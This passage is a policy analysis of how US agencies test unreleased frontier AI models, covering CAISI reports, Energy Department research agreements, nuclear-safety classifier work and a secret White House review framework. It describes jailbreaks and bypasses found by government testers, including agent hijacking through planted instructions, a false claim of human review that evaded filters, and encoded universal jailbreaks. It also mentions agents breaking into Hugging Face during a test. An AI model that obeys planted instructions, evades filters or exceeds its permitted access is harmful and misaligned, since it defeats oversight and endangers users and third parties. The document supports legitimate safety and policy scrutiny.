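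The same happened with OpenAI's o1, but the delay was shorter. OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. OpenAI's launch document, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the government tests but describes them as "not included in this report". Customers could therefore learn at launch that two governments had tested the model, but they could not read the findings until 13 days later.

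The institutes tested an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. It lacked the full set of safeguards planned for release, and it had faults in how it used software tools and formatted its answers, which the testers had to work around (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. Unlike the Claude report, the o1 report has no section on safeguards, perhaps because the developer had not finished them.

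In the American test, o1 solved 45% of the same 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others had completed. The two published accounts disagree about the British tests. The technical report gives o1 a 46% success rate on "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, equal to the best comparison model, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1's rate as 36%. Outsiders would need the test records to find out which figure is right.

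At this stage, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were already reading transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and giving opinions on its strengths and limits. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Unless OpenAI consented separately, the original MOU or some document under it must therefore have let the institute show people outside NIST how a developer's unreleased model behaved.

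### The companies' accounts of September 2025

The next findings came from the developers on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the American and British testers had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for a user. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's design, and it later attacked the released version. Its staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had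 logged in.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say when CAISI discovered the flaws, but it dates the collaboration to July, so the public probably learned of them some weeks after the fix, when the details were of little use to attackers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) deals mainly with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to jailbreak a model. The testers examined several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found flaws both before and after deployment. Falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request could bypass the filters entirely. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. This was a universal jailbreak, one that works across many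 kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

Anthropic said it had patched the false-review flaw. It said it was still using another universal jailbreak, which the testers' automated system had recently produced, to improve its safeguards. Anthropic may therefore have disclosed the second jailbreak before fully fixing it, although it gave too little detail for a reader to repeat the attack.

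The post also shows how extensive the access could be. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models without any protections, prototypes of new filters, internal documents on the filters' design and direct access to the filters' scores. The company and the testers were in contact every day at critical stages. Such extensive access probably reflects Anthropic's willingness as much as the terms of its agreement.

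Neither government published its own report on these findings. UK AISI referred readers to the companies' websites in a short note, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. NIST did the same on 25 September 2025 in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

This left the companies to choose what to include. Anthropic gave no success rates or dates for the attacks and didn't say which government had found which flaw. OpenAI gave more detail about ChatGPT Agent, but readers could learn of UK AISI's favourable view of the agent's biological safeguards only from OpenAI's summary. In the Claude report ten months earlier, UK AISI had stated its own unfavourable conclusion.

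The change of publisher doesn't prove that the renegotiated agreements gave developers more control. The developers published flaws in their products, whereas most of the 2024 results measured what a model could do. Software companies customarily announce a security flaw themselves once they have fixed it, and only the developer can freely describe how its own filters work. But that custom doesn't extend to a model's abilities, such as skill at hacking, which a company can't repair the way it repairs a faulty filter.

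### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some on leading models that remained unreleased. NIST didn't name the models or their developers. It has published at least seven reports on tests of particular models or groups of models:

| Report | Models tested | Developer | Did testers need its cooperation? |
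|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | No, open-weight |
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | Yes, before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Yes, before release |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | No, open-weight |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | No, open-weight |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | No, open-weight |
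| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | No, open-weight |

Only two of these reports describe pre-release tests under the agreements. The Llama report came from a trial run with the British and Singaporean institutes, which wanted to practise testing together rather than, in NIST's words, "to produce novel test results".

Two reports out of 40 evaluations would be 5%, but NIST doesn't define an evaluation. If it counts each subject separately, the two joint reports cover seven American evaluations, four of Claude and three of o1, which would be about one in six. By either count, government reports cover only a small share of the work, though the companies' posts also reveal parts of other tests.

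Withholding some test results is easy to justify. A result on an abandoned model may be of little use to the public, and a report on a model still in development could reveal the developer's plans to competitors. These reasons become weaker once a model is on sale. Even an unreleased model can cause harm, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

The centre can also use what it learns without publishing a result. In October 2026, now under the name CAISSI, it helped write guidance on AI agents that act against their operators' rules. The guidance draws on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month, the AI company Scale, in partnership with the centre, published a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop,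 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Developers can learn from both how to test or contain a model, but neither replaces the results for a particular model.

### The Chinese models as a contrast

CAISI doesn't need anyone's permission to publish its findings on DeepSeek's models. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors with the developer's recommended settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek could not withdraw access or demand to review the report. Some of the tests are private, but anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat most of the work, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the early version of o1.

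The results are also more detailed than anything in the companies' 2025 posts. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

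Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that government testers had found universal jailbreaks against its filters. CAISI used a common technique on DeepSeek and the American comparison models, while those who tested Anthropic's filters were specialists with inside information, so the two accounts are consistent. But someone who read only NIST's website would have seen the 8% figure for American models and no figure for how often the specialists succeeded.

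This skew is real but only partial, because CAISI uses released American models for comparison and so publishes some of their results. In the DeepSeek V4 report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score at 32% from a sample. NIST presents these figures as evidence that DeepSeek lags by about eight months. Someone worried about cyberattacks could also take them as evidence that the most capable hacking model in the table is American.

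The reports also include some findings favourable to Chinese developers. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. NIST published the assessment on 17 July, after the reported June halt to public reports.

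The need for consent explains only part of the imbalance. CAISI could have published a report on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, without asking OpenAI, but the model appears only as a comparison in the DeepSeek report and in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The other likely cause is political. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess both American and "adversary" systems, but its instruction to publish concerns Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". Even if all five developers gave up any right to review reports, CAISI would still have a stronger instruction to publish on their Chinese rivals.

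### The water-plant finding under these agreements

If CAISI made the water-plant finding two months before release, while testing a model with reduced safeguards from one of the five developers, that developer would almost certainly hear about it first. The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before release in 2024, and CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI immediately.

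The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would probably learn of it too, since its experts read the o1 transcripts and NIST allows testers from across government to take part. The Environmental Protection Agency is less certain to hear of it. If the agency has nobody on the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI would need some other permission to brief it, or would have to leave out any information that belongs to the developer. British officials knew about the 2024 results because their own institute helped produce them, but NIST doesn't mention the UK in its 2026 announcement.

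None of the public statements describes a way to warn the plants' operators or the maker of the controllers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could warn them without naming the AI model, but NIST has not disclosed the terms that determine whether the agency may use a developer's test for that purpose.

CAISI could follow the 2024 reports and publish the success rate without describing the attack. But both reports appeared after release, so if CAISI kept to that timing, customers would start using the model before they could read the finding. The reports are also weak evidence of what would happen after an alarming result, because neither contained a finding as serious as this one. The institutes found that o1 performed largely on par with models already on sale. The upgraded Claude beat such models on several tests but solved only about a third of the public hacking challenges.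 A developer whose unreleased model could take over a water plant would have far more reason to use any power it had to block the report. It might also end the test, and if its agreement is a non-binding MOU, CAISI probably could not force it to restore access. Officials might classify the result as well.

OpenAI waited for a fix to ChatGPT Agent, its own product, which it could repair within one business day. Waiting would be harder in the water-plant case, because the developer could quickly strengthen its model's safeguards but could not repair the controllers. Their maker would have to write a fix and each plant would have to install it, which could take months or years. If the developer published once its own safeguards were ready, many plants would still be vulnerable, but if everyone waited for the plants, the model might be on sale long before the public learned what it had done in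 the test.

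## Agreements with the Energy Department's national laboratories

A realistic test of an attack on a water plant requires industrial controllers, or a close imitation of them, and people who know how such plants fail. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons requires people who can recognise correct answers, which are often classified. The Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories have both kinds of expertise. Some, Idaho in particular, keep industrial control equipment on which staff can practise attacks. The laboratories that design nuclear weapons work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the department.

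A developer that works with these laboratories signs an agreement under the department's own rules, which differ from NIST's on who may see a company's secrets and who may publish.

### Who signs, and who approves

Companies and universities run nearly all the laboratories for the government under contract. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which the government runs itself, according to NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026). At the other laboratories, the developer signs the agreement with the contractor. Idaho National Laboratory's contractor is Battelle Energy Alliance, according to an older fact sheet from the laboratory, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)*.

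The contractor's staff are not federal employees, so unlike NIST's testers, they probably can't be imprisoned under the Trade Secrets Act for disclosing a developer's secrets. The developer has to rely instead on the CRADA and on the contractor's duty to the department to make its employees protect marked information.

The department still decides what a contractor may sign. The current rules, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), let a contractor approve a low-risk project alone if it fits a scope of work that the department has already approved. The department reviews riskier or unfamiliar projects. Classified work can take the quicker route only with specific approval from a federal security official, and the department's intelligence office must approve any work under these agreements for intelligence programmes. A contractor probably could not approve a test of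 an unreleased model against water-plant controllers alone unless the department had already cleared that kind of work.

The previous version of these rules, the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), included a complete model agreement with optional clauses. In August 2026 the department moved its standard agreements to a separate guide. The terms below come from the 2016 model and from the department's *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2019), a version with many of the blanks filled in. NETL's form of February 2026 defines the main categories of information in almost the same words, so the basic scheme has probably not changed. Laboratories can adapt the text, and a developer with good lawyers would try to negotiate changes.

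### What the developer brings

Under the model agreement, information is proprietary only if it was developed at private expense outside the CRADA, is marked, and is a trade secret or confidential commercial information. If a developer's engineer explains a safeguard to the testers in a meeting, the 2019 version requires the developer to identify the information as proprietary at the time and confirm this in a marked written summary within 30 days.

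A model is harder to mark as proprietary than a document is. The Department of Energy advised in its 2016 guidance that parties wanting to protect software or equipment include it in the definition of proprietary information. A cautious developer would therefore name the model, its weights and its hidden instructions in that definition.

The words "outside of this CRADA" could cause a problem for a developer whose engineers remove the model's refusals as part of the joint project. The reduced-safeguard model might count as information generated under the agreement, and the government has unlimited rights in generated information unless another clause restricts them. The developer could avoid a dispute by making that version at its own expense before the project starts and lending it to the laboratory already marked.

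In the 2019 version, the laboratory's promise of secrecy lasts five years from the start of the agreement. It ends sooner for information that becomes public through no fault of the laboratory, or that laboratory employees develop without having seen the developer's version. The CRADA statute also bars the laboratory from disclosing a partner's secrets and sets no end date, so the laboratory still couldn't post the weights online in the sixth year.

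The laboratory may not show proprietary information to outsiders without the developer's written approval, "except to Government employees who are subject to" the Trade Secrets Act. This exception is the most important term for the water-plant finding. The agreement defines the government as the whole federal government and its agencies. On a plain reading, the laboratory could brief the Environmental Protection Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on a developer's secrets without asking the developer, and the officials wouldn't have to sign anything.

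The CRADA statute is unclear on whether such a briefing counts as disclosure, but the department's model agreement settles the question in the government's favour. The model agreement is also much less strict than NIST's practice under nondisclosure agreements. The developer cannot negotiate the exception out, because the department's 2016 guidance forbids contractors to give up federal employees' right to see proprietary information. The developer can ask for an optional clause that lets Energy Department employees see the information only at the laboratory, and only if they need it for their work. As written, the on-site rule wouldn't apply to employees of other agencies.

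### What the testers find

Neither side has to keep results secret unless someone marks them as "protected CRADA information", the department's term for results that the CRADA statute lets a laboratory protect.

Each party may mark what its own employees produce, but may mark the other party's results only if the other party agrees. In the water-plant case, the laboratory's staff run the test, so the developer could not make the result secret without the laboratory's agreement. It would have to get that agreement quickly, because the 2016 guidance requires the parties to decide on marking when they produce the information, not at the end of the project.

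Both parties must keep a marked result confidential for up to five years after it is produced. If the laboratory marked its own result, the developer would therefore need the laboratory's agreement before describing it in a system card. Federal employees may still see marked results, and the department can have them sent to its other laboratories for government use.

In 2026 the Department of Energy set out how to get the statute's longer protection of up to 30 years. The contractor and the developer must justify the request in writing, and can cite the technology's maturity or national security. A company launching its model in two months would struggle to justify 30 years of protection on the grounds that the technology needs that long to reach the market.

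Some laboratories may not mark their results as protected. US export rules largely exempt "fundamental research", meaning research that the scientists intend to publish, and universities with many foreign staff and students rely on this exemption. The 2016 order therefore includes an optional clause for university-run laboratories, stating that the laboratory doesn't intend to mark its own results as protected. A developer that signed this clause would have little contractual protection if the laboratory published a damaging result, unless the result revealed the developer's own secrets.

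### Publication, inventions and the public record

Before either party publishes, the other has 30 days to send written objections "to be considered by the publishing Party". The developer can object on any ground, including embarrassment or bad timing, whereas members of NIST's consortium may object only to protect proprietary information. But the laboratory only has to consider the objection, and can then publish anyway if it leaves out proprietary information and anything marked as protected. The developer can publish over the laboratory's objections on the same terms and, unlike a consortium member, doesn't have to wait for the government to publish first.

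The department's 2016 guidance also tells parties to quickly publish results that need no protection. The model agreement requires an abstract for public release when the parties sign, and a final report to the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information when the work ends. The 2026 order still requires the final report, though the parties can mark parts of it as confidential. Under the 2016 guidance, the outside party's name can never count as proprietary, so a developer that signed a standard CRADA with a laboratory could not expect to keep its involvement secret on commercial grounds.

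A developer may value the invention terms more. Ownership works much as it does in NIST's usual CRADA. The developer can choose an exclusive licence to the contractor's inventions for an agreed use, at a reasonable price. If laboratory staff invented a filter that spotted attempts to attack industrial controllers, the developer might be able to stop competitors from using it, which NIST's consortium would not allow. The government keeps a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use every invention, so it could run the filter on its own systems.

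The government also gets a copyright licence to reproduce and distribute written results, except for confidential parts. In the 2019 version, whoever writes software during the project must deposit the source code with a department software centre. This software could include the attack simulator or a new safeguard, so before signing, the developer would have to decide which code its engineers would write under the agreement and which they would write elsewhere.

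### Tests that the developer pays for

A developer can also hire a laboratory. The department calls this a Strategic Partnership Project, and defines it as work for outsiders, or the use of its facilities, without direct funding from the department's budget. The 2016 guidance also allows a company to pay the whole cost of a CRADA if it collaborates in the research and contributes something other than money, such as staff time.

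The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), the order that governs this work, doesn't settle whether a customer that pays for a test owns the results or decides whether to publish them, though the customer would normally expect both. The order requires laboratories to protect a customer's marked information and leaves the standard agreements to a separate guide. It doesn't require a final technical report like the one CRADA partners must deliver, though the department's general rules on scientific reporting may still require one. Outsiders would therefore need to see the contract to know whether the developer could keep the water-plant finding unpublished.

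The order lets a laboratory sell a test only if the work fits the laboratory's mission and does not put it in direct competition with American private businesses. A standard set of hacking challenges might fail the second condition, because private evaluators already run them for developers. A test that uses full-size control equipment or needs classified knowledge would be easier to justify.

### The 2024 agreement between the departments

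A laboratory may not need its own agreement to get access to a developer's model. In the summer of 2024, the Energy and Commerce departments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on AI testing. Under it, Commerce, acting through NIST, leads negotiations with AI companies for access to models, including access for the Energy Department's tests. The second signature is dated 22 August, a week before NIST announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

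The Energy and Commerce departments divided the work by subject. The Energy Department leads classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological dangers, and carries out both kinds of test for chemical and biological dangers. It does this testing before and after a model's release. Commerce leads unclassified tests on a longer list of dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

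Neither department leads on classified cyber tests, the category that would include the water-plant finding if officials classified it. The MOU is broad enough for a laboratory to run such a test, but it doesn't establish who would be in charge. The National Security Agency's later classified benchmark may cover some of this testing.

The agreement lets the Energy and Commerce departments share information fairly freely. They intend to exchange evaluations, testing techniques and results. The Energy Department will brief Commerce staff on classified conclusions if the staff have the right clearance and a need to know. Commerce can put the laboratories in touch with foreign governments and private evaluators.

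If the departments need to exchange a developer's confidential information, their lawyers and the two officials named as coordinators must negotiate any further agreement required to protect it. Laboratory staff also need a separate agreement to take part in NIST's consortium. If CAISI obtained an unreleased model under its own agreement and sent it to Idaho for the water-plant test, Idaho's standard CRADA terms would not automatically apply, because the developer would have signed nothing with the contractor. CAISI's unpublished agreement, and any further agreement between the departments, would determine whether Idaho could publish the results.

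The MOU creates no legally binding obligations, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. Otherwise it lasts five years, until August 2029. It refers to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the departments signed it under statutory powers, so the revocation alone did not end it.

### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the testers used the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic arranged through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier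 model in such an environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both models were already public when the tests became known, so the tests don't show how the National Nuclear Security Administration would handle an unreleased model. The companies and officials publicly call the arrangement a partnership, which could mean a cooperative research and development agreement, a memorandum of understanding or something else.

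Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the tests by November 2024, as Firstpost noted. It published an account of the project, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, in August 2025. After a year of testing, NNSA had drawn up a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

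The two sides then checked the classifier using artificial prompts, because NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these prompts from examples that NNSA provided. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

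In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves relatively few harmless ones on which to detect false alarms. In real use, the classifier soon wrongly flagged conversations about the news when events in the Middle East made nuclear weapons a common topic. Anthropic says a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised these as harmless.

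Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was using the classifier on a limited amount of traffic. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

Anthropic's account reports how often the classifier detects a dangerous conversation, but it gives no figures for the original question of how much nuclear weapons knowledge Claude had and how often it gave the testers useful help. There is good reason for caution, because a precise account of what the model got right could confirm for a weapons designer which of its answers to trust. A general statement of whether Claude provided more than a student could find in a library would carry much less risk, but Anthropic's account doesn't include one.

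### When the developer may not hear the result

A company can test its own model for most dangers and grade the answers itself, but it may not be allowed to know the right answers to questions about nuclear weapons. If a laboratory told Anthropic's engineers that an answer was correct, it would be confirming a secret to people without clearance. Even a list of failed test questions could reveal which topics the government considers sensitive. The government considers information on the design of nuclear weapons classified no matter who produces it, and that might include information produced by a commercial model.

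The developer could then have a model with a serious flaw but not be allowed to learn what the flaw is. The 2024 MOU doesn't help, because it provides for briefing Commerce staff, but not companies, on classified results.

A developer can employ people with security clearances to read the transcripts and judge how serious the problem is. That may be enough to decide to delay a release. But these employees can't explain the details to uncleared colleagues, probably including most of the engineers who would repair the model. The company itself may also need approval. The 2016 model agreement has optional terms for reviewing foreign ownership or influence when classified information is involved, and large AI developers often have foreign investors.

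A laboratory can also write a version of the result that the engineers are allowed to see, as NNSA did with its list of warning signs. This worked reasonably well for a classifier, which only has to recognise a dangerous conversation. It would work less well for removing dangerous knowledge from the model, because the engineers would need to know what to remove. The laboratory could partly compensate by testing each attempted repair and reporting only whether the model still failed. It would then need continued access after the first round of tests, and staff with time to repeat them.

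### The water-plant finding at a national laboratory

If the developer and Idaho's contractor signed a CRADA on the department's model terms, and nobody classified the result, the laboratory could brief federal officials at once, including on the developer's secrets. It could also leave its own result unmarked and tell the plants' operators and the controllers' maker about the weakness, without mentioning the developer or how it had altered the model.

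The exception for federal employees does not cover allied governments, so the laboratory would need the developer's approval to share proprietary information with them. It could share unmarked results, subject to export controls, which might well apply to a working attack.

Publication would take longer. The developer would have 30 days to object, after which the laboratory could publish the finding even if the developer objected, still a month before customers could use the model. The agreement doesn't define publication, so the developer might argue that a notice to thousands of water companies also required 30 days' review. The parties would do well to agree on a definition in advance.

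A developer might well refuse these terms for an unreleased model. It could ask for a stronger publication clause, pay for a Strategic Partnership Project instead, or lend the model only through CAISI. It would also be negotiating with a contractor that wants access to the model and perhaps further work from the company. The department's review of riskier projects offers some protection against a contractor that gives away too much, but the reviewers mainly consider national security, American competitiveness and the handling of federally funded research, and it isn't their job to ensure that the public hears about a dangerous model.

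If officials classified the finding, most of these rights would be of little use. Cleared federal staff could still learn of it, and the laboratory could give the developer a list of signs that a user was preparing an attack on industrial equipment. The developer could build a filter from that list without learning how the attack worked. The maker of the controllers could not repair them using such a list, because its engineers would need to know the exact weakness.

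## The unpublished White House framework for early access

The Energy and Commerce departments' 2024 agreement left nobody in charge of classified cyber tests. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, filled that gap by giving the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks. The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could lend the government their most capable models.

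The White House says it finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but hasn't published it. The order is public, but outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters and from a government letter refusing to release the text.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The definition depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security lead this work. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting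 through NIST, but the order does not guarantee CAISI a part in the testing.

The framework should let a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

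The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this correctly, but journalists have often described it as 30 days before public release, as Forlini (2026) did in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If a developer planned to supply its partners on 1 March and the public on 1 May, the government's 30 days would begin at the end of January and finish two months before the public release. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so they could also be a day apart. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could comply by offering one week.

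Under the order, access must come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, with the details left to the framework. A restriction on use matters because the government is a customer for these models as well as a tester. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without a restriction on use, an agency that received a model to test its hacking skills might also use it for hacking.

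The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on a contract or on other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act.

Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises mandatory licensing or government approval before release, but the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Forlini reported that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. After that, a developer may not feel free to decline an invitation. An analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, suggested that participation may prove close to mandatory in practice.

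### What "such a determination" means

One sentence in section 3 of the order has caused an argument about the NSA director's powers. The sentence before it directs officials to assess models' cyber capabilities and "determine the threshold" for designating a model as covered, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The disputed sentence then provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with several other officials.

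Many readers take this to mean that the director decides whether a particular model is covered. Nolan (2026) described it this way in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The order supports her reading a few lines later, where it refers to developers asking the government "to determine" whether their models meet the designation. On the strictest grammatical reading, the director instead sets the threshold, because that is the only thing to be determined in the previous sentence.

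Senator Ted Budd reads the phrase as also covering the sharing of assessments. The argument for this is that somebody has to decide when sharing is "appropriate", and that word comes immediately before "such a determination". It seems the weakest reading, because the order never calls sharing a determination and appears to give that task to all the leading departments together. But if Budd is right, Homeland Security could not send a developer the results for its own model unless the NSA director agreed.

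Even on Budd's reading, the director's power covers only "such assessments", meaning those from the classified benchmarking process. It doesn't obviously cover CAISI's own unclassified tests, so it is a weak legal basis for the reported halt to the centre's public reports. The public gains little under any of the readings, since the order mentions sharing results only with developers and researchers.

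The NSA director has wide discretion whichever reading is right. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS that giving the director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

### From 90 days to 30

According to Gizmodo, which relied on anonymously sourced reporting by Axios, a leaked May draft of the order gave the government a 90-day window under a voluntary framework. The final order cut that to 30 days. The government has refused to release a draft dated 24 May, so outsiders can't confirm the 90-day figure or see who asked for the change.

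The longest American period, 30 calendar days, contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it roughly matches the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice.

In that time, a prepared team could run its existing tests, correct faults in them, try to get past the model's safeguards and repeat the most worrying results. If it already had a simulated water plant, it could attack that too. It probably could not build a realistic simulation from scratch, and it would struggle to test several rounds of repairs because the developer needs time to make each one. If the framework gave developers a 30-day publication review, as the NIST consortium and the Energy Department do, the review alone would use up the period.

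Ninety days would have given testers time to build a modest new test and check at least one repair. It would also have delayed developers by a quarter in a fast-moving market, and the model might have changed so much by the end that the early results no longer applied. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could leave gaps if it is too short to identify the risks. Whether it is too short depends partly on how much testers can prepare before the developer hands over the model.

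### What the framework reportedly contains

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, citing several people briefed on White House meetings that day. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It reportedly excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

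This differs from the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models and relies on a threshold score. "National security risks" could also include biological or nuclear dangers. Axios' sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. A month later, one person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

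A developer's lawyers might dislike such a vague test, but the vagueness may not matter much while only a handful of companies build these models and all of them talk to the White House. It would matter more to a company approaching the frontier for the first time.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This would avoid the difficulty of testing an unfinished version, as happened with OpenAI's o1, but it leaves the developer less time to change the model. It could also mean that testers receive the model with its refusals intact. The published accounts don't mention versions with reduced safeguards.

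During the review, the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from more than one office would take part. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, but presented that as an inference.

If she is right, the framework goes further than any other American arrangement, because it would limit how a company uses its own unreleased model. There is good reason to want such a limit, because in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test involving an unreleased model. But engineers need access to a model to repair its safeguards. A complete 30-day ban would prevent them from fixing what the testers found, so the limits presumably have exceptions.

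According to Axios, the final text contains no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models before release. Axios's sources also said in September that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

### Who has seen it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished text with a larger group. Forlini listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present, and Nolan added Google. The White House didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies were essentially relying on memory, Axios reported in September.

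Leaving the framework unpublished is odd even for a voluntary scheme, because a company that wants to follow the rules can't check them. If the company and an official disagree about what the rules require, only the official has the text.

Companies outside the meetings know even less about the framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported their argument that secrecy favours the largest developers, and noted that the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. This and Forlini's account could both be true, because a few small companies could have attended while most did not.

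Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review that could delay their releases, and some people told Nolan that this might help companies trying to catch up. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government seemed to have approved them. Some didn't know whether they could volunteer an open-weight model for review.

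The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials, but this loss is limited because DeepSeek probably wouldn't give the NSA early access to its models anyway.

### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The order's ban on mandatory licensing is evidence against this complaint, but the treatment of Anthropic in June makes it hard to dismiss.

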